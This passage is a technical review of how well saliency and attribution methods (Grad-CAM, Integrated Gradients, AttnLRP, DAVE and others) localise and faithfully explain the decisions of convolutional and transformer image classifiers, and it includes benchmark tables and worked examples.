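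Pretraining helped in some cases. On the pet dataset, pretraining ResNet-50 on ImageNet raised Grad-CAM's accuracy from 0.373 to 0.458. Of the 60 tests of pretraining, 15 favoured the pretrained network and 15 favoured the one trained from scratch, but half of the tests involved a DenseNet that was pretrained on chest X-rays and failed to converge on two of the three datasets.

### Near-zero scores on collapsed lungs

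On the pneumothorax X-rays, Relevance Rank Accuracy never exceeded 0.033, although most of the networks classified reasonably well. Cedro and Chlebus suggest that the networks may rely on cues outside the marked regions, such as imaging artefacts. They also note that these regions average only 1.4% of the image, which makes the metric very sensitive to small errors.

I think the size of the marked region explains most of the difference from the other datasets. With ResNet-18, Integrated Gradients scored about twice as high as a random map on pneumothorax, but only 1.2 times as high on the pets. Compared with a random map, then, the maps with near-zero scores are no worse than the others. Grad-CAM is also at a disadvantage because one cell of a ResNet's final grid covers 1,024 pixels, while the average marked region covers only 709.

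None of this shows which part of the image the network used. A direct check would be to replace the marked region with plausible healthy tissue and see whether the output changes. If it doesn't, the network was using something else, and a map that doesn't highlight the collapsed lung could be faithful. A doctor would want to know about this problem, but it would be a fault in the network rather than the map.

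### Accuracy, adversarial training and confidence

*How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?* (Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues, 2022) compared nine attribution methods on 12 convolutional ImageNet networks. Ten of the networks were standard and adversarially trained versions of five architectures. Adversarial training uses images with small changes chosen to mislead the network. The other two networks were ResNet-50s trained on a mix of ordinary and altered images.

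More accurate networks didn't produce better-localised maps. DenseNet-161 was the most accurate of the five standard networks, at 77.1%, but ResNet-50 had the best average rank over four metrics. AlexNet, the least accurate, did worst on localisation, so accuracy may still matter when it is low.

Adversarial training made the gradient, Integrated Gradients and SHAP maps significantly better at locating the object. It made no significant difference to Grad-CAM or to methods that alter the image. This fits the idea that such training removes the network's response to fine noise, which gradients amplify and coarser methods don't pick up. Adversarial training also lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.2% to 56.3%. The ResNet-50s trained on both kinds of image avoided this loss, reaching up to 77.3%, and their localisation scores fell between those of the standard and the adversarially trained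 versions.

Adversarially trained networks always scored better on deletion, while standard networks always scored better on insertion. Differences in confidence seem to explain this. Suppose a standard network gives the correct class a probability of 0.90 and a robust one gives it 0.50, and deletion reduces each probability to an average of 20% of its starting value. The deletion scores are then 0.18 and 0.10. Because lower is better, the robust network appears to have the better map even if the two maps are identical. Across networks, Nourelahi and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.88 between average confidence and average deletion score. They advise against using either test to compare networks whose confidence differs. Dividing each curve by its starting probability, or reporting the improvement over a random map, would remove at least part of the problem.

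### Thirteen methods on eight networks

The networks in *Does Explainability Transfer?* differ much more in design. ResNet-50 is the only purely convolutional one. In ViT-B/16, every patch can attend to every other patch in each layer. Swin-B restricts attention to small windows that shift between layers, PVT-v2 attends to a downsampled copy of the image, and MaxViT-S alternates between windows and a sparse grid across the whole image. MobileViT-v2 mixes convolutions with attention. The two EfficientViT networks use linear attention, which omits the softmax and needs less computation. All eight classified the same 1,000 photographs from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with exact outlines of the objects.

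The benchmark's pointing game is very easy. The boxes around the objects are so large that a random point lands inside 61% of the time, and Grad-CAM reached 100% on three networks. A stricter metric, the share of attribution inside the object's exact outline, separates the results more. A random map would score 0.18 on this metric.

| Share of attribution on the object | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | MaxViT-S | EfficientViT-B2 | Swin-B | PVT-v2 |
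|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| VarGrad | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.42 |

Grad-CAM's good results on ResNet-50 carried over to ViT-B/16 and MaxViT-S but not to EfficientViT-B2, where VarGrad put twice as much of its attribution on the object as Grad-CAM did. The plain gradient did worse on every transformer in the table than on ResNet-50.

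Robustness varied even more. The next table gives Max-Sensitivity, where lower values mean steadier maps.

| Max-Sensitivity | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | MaxViT-S | EfficientViT-B2 | Swin-B | PVT-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.77 | 2.69 | 1.12 | 0.93 | 1.24 | 0.89 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| VarGrad | 0.61 | 16.41 | 3.07 | 0.74 | 73.49 | 0.86 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.27 | 1.94 | 0.29 | 1.70 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
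| Grad-CAM++ | 0.19 | 17.18 | 1.74 | 1.68 | 0.21 | 0.17 |

A few images greatly raise the largest averages. In a repeat of the test on 100 images with ViT-B/16, Grad-CAM++ had a mean of 18.1 but a median of only 2.0. Grad-CAM's average on the same network fell from 1.94 to 0.27 in the repeat, which used a different implementation, so its apparent instability there may come from the software.

On the pointing game, the rankings of methods on two networks had an average correlation of 0.35, falling to 0.17 between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2. This doesn't prove that transformers cause the disagreement, because the benchmark includes only one convolutional network and so can't show how well two of them would agree. Duan and colleagues found that rankings often change between convolutional networks too. Eight of the eleven methods also scored at least 0.92 on ResNet-50, so tiny differences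 decide their order. All 33 pointing-game scores for PVT-v2, MobileViT-v2 and EfficientViT-B1 are multiples of 0.02. That would happen with a sample of 50 images but almost certainly not with 1,000, so these scores may come from a smaller sample than the paper states.

The benchmark provides the least evidence about faithfulness. Its Faithfulness Correlation scores barely differed between methods, partly because of the small number of samples. It probably also mattered that each sample removed only 224 of 50,176 pixels (0.4% of the image), and that the researchers took the absolute value of every map before running any test, which turns evidence against a class into evidence for it. A second test, the Faithfulness Estimate, removes pixels in larger groups. Its scores were larger but inconsistent, with SmoothGrad scoring 0.107 on ResNet-50 and −0.328 on MaxViT-S. The differences between methods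 on this test narrowly missed significance after correction (p = 0.055).

### What patches and attention do to a gradient

A vision transformer multiplies every patch of pixels by the same matrix of weights W to get a token. If g is the gradient that arrives at a patch's token, the gradient at its pixels is

Wᵀg

so every patch repeats some mixture of the same few patterns. With patches of two pixels, weights of 1 and −1, and g = 5 everywhere, the pixel gradients read 5, −5, 5, −5 across the image, whatever it shows. Strided convolutions cause checkerboards in the same way, but a stride of 16 pixels makes a much coarser and more visible grid than a stride of two.

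Attention adds another problem, because the network computes the weights with which it mixes tokens from the tokens themselves. Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, write each layer as L(X)X plus a constant, where L(X) is a matrix that depends on the input X. The derivative then has two parts:

L(X) + (change of L with X) · X

The first part is what the layer did to this input. The second is how the layer's behavior would change if the input changed slightly, and it can be much larger than the first. For example, consider a single token with value x and attention weight σ(10(x − 1)), where σ is here the S-shaped logistic function. At x = 1, the weight and the output are both 0.5. The gradient is 0.5 + 2.5 = 3, so gradient times input assigns the token six times the entire output.

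*XAI for Transformers* (2022) likewise names attention heads and layer normalisation, which rescales each token, as the main reasons gradient explanations of transformers are unreliable.

Grad-CAM has a different weakness because it assumes that a cell's evidence came from the pixels beneath it. According to the benchmark, linear attention breaks this link in EfficientViT, where every cell draws on the whole image. In support of this, the strength of EfficientViT's final features varied about half as much across the image as in Swin-B. But every cell in ViT-B/16 also draws on the whole image, and Grad-CAM did well on that network. Changing only the type of attention in a single network would be a better test. The networks also range from 9 to 88 million parameters, so size could account for part of any difference between them.

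The explanation for Grad-CAM++ is more specific. Instead of averaging the gradient, this method weights each position by

D₂ / (2D₂ + S)

where D₂ is the second derivative of the class score at that position and S is a sum that involves third derivatives. If D₂ = 1 and S = −1.9, the weight is 10. If S = −2.1, it is −10. With global attention, S combines many terms of both signs and can easily come close to −2D₂. This fits the pattern in the table, where Grad-CAM++ is far less steady than Grad-CAM on ViT-B/16 and MaxViT-S but almost identical to it on Swin-B and PVT-v2. The researchers didn't measure the denominator itself.

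Their hypothesis about VarGrad on Swin-B is less convincing. They suggest that the noise VarGrad adds makes tokens cross the borders between windows, but noise changes a token's values, not its position. The result may come from only a handful of extreme images.

### Two methods made for transformers

Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, extend LRP with rules for attention. Where the network multiplies attention weights by token values, each factor gets half of the score. The half that goes to the attention weights then has to pass through the softmax. With xᵢ for the softmax's inputs, sᵢ for its outputs and Rᵢ for the scores that arrive at the outputs, input i receives

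xᵢ · ( Rᵢ − sᵢ · Σⱼ Rⱼ )

For inputs of 1 and 0, the softmax returns 0.73 and 0.27. If a score of 1 arrives at the first output, 0.27 passes to the first input and nothing to the second. The remaining 0.73 goes to a constant term, on the grounds that a softmax returns positive weights even when all its inputs are zero.

Achtibat and colleagues saw much more noise in vision transformers than in language models, so for images they add a rule in the linear layers that favours positive contributions. This may make the maps cleaner but less faithful, since Rao and colleagues found that a similar setting could make LRP highlight photographs that had no effect on the output.

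DAVE takes a simpler approach to attention and holds it fixed. It keeps L(X), drops the other part of the derivative, and multiplies the result by the input. In the example above, this gives the token 0.5, which is exactly the output. DAVE then repeats the calculation on 50 slightly rotated, shifted and sometimes mirrored copies of the image with added noise, moves each result back into place and averages them:

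DAVE(x) = x · E[ τ⁻¹( W(τ(x + ε)) ) ]

Here τ is the random movement, ε is the noise, and W is the product of the matrices L over all layers. The grid pattern stays with the patches when the picture moves, so it falls on a different part of the picture each time and averages out. Evidence that belongs to the picture stays in the same place on it.

Holding attention fixed can leave out part of the explanation. Suppose f = x₁x₂, where x₁ determines how much attention x₂ receives, and both equal 1. DAVE's rule attributes the whole output to x₂ and none to x₁, although setting x₁ to zero would make the output zero. AttnLRP's rule for products gives each input ½, as do Integrated Gradients and SHAP. In a real transformer, the same pixels usually affect both the attention and the values, so the omission should be less severe.

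The table shows localisation scores, in percent, on grids of four photographs. An attribution spread evenly over the grid would score 25. The four networks have the same basic design and size but were trained differently. DINO learned from unlabelled photographs, and its classifier was added afterwards. Chefer-LRP is an older method that combines the attention maps of successive layers.

| Method | ViT-B/16 | DeiT-B/16 | DeiT-III-B/16 | DINO ViT-B/16 |
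|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 32.7 | 30.3 | 30.0 | 33.3 |
| SmoothGrad | 34.3 | 30.2 | 31.5 | 33.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 39.9 | 36.1 | 31.7 | 37.0 |
| Chefer-LRP | 55.0 | 55.5 | 52.3 | 50.0 |
| AttnLRP | 58.4 | 54.6 | 53.8 | 37.5 |
| DAVE | 60.2 | 63.5 | 65.8 | 51.3 |

Both AttnLRP and DAVE improve greatly on ordinary gradients for the first three networks. DAVE's lead over the best alternative ranges from 1.4 to 11.9 points. SmoothGrad's low scores show that adding noise and averaging isn't enough alone. Running AttnLRP on DAVE's 50 moved copies would show how much of the remaining lead comes from the averaging and how much from the way DAVE treats attention. AttnLRP's drop from 58.4 to 37.5 on DINO suggests that training can matter as much as design.

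On a second localisation metric, the share of positive attribution inside the object's box, DAVE led on three of the four networks but scored 78.6% on ViT-B/16, below Chefer-LRP's 80.8%. The evidence for faithfulness is weaker. When Wróbel and colleagues removed the lowest-scored pixels first, the class probability fell least with DAVE. Any map that outlines the object would do well on this test, because the object stays intact until late.

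In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, AttnLRP's maps on ViT-B/16 were also much steadier than those of gradient times input, with a Max-Sensitivity of 0.93 against 3.29. They hit the object's box 83% of the time, compared with 93% for Grad-CAM. The benchmark didn't test AttnLRP on the other six transformers because the published software has no rules for their kinds of attention. *Revisiting LRP* also reports that existing versions of LRP for transformers lose part of the score because they ignore the positional encoding, which marks each token's position.

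### Building the network for its explanation

Wróbel and colleagues also tested B-cos transformers, which replace the usual linear layers with ones that push the weights to line up with the input during training. With such a network, even gradient times input scored 55.7% on the grids, compared with 30 to 33% for the four ordinary transformers. The B-cos network's built-in explanation scored 79.7%, and DAVE raised this to 84.0%.

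That is a far bigger gain than any from adding layers or parameters, and it agrees with Hesse and colleagues' finding that networks designed to be explained had more faithful attribution maps. It doesn't help a network already in use unless its owner retrains or replaces it.
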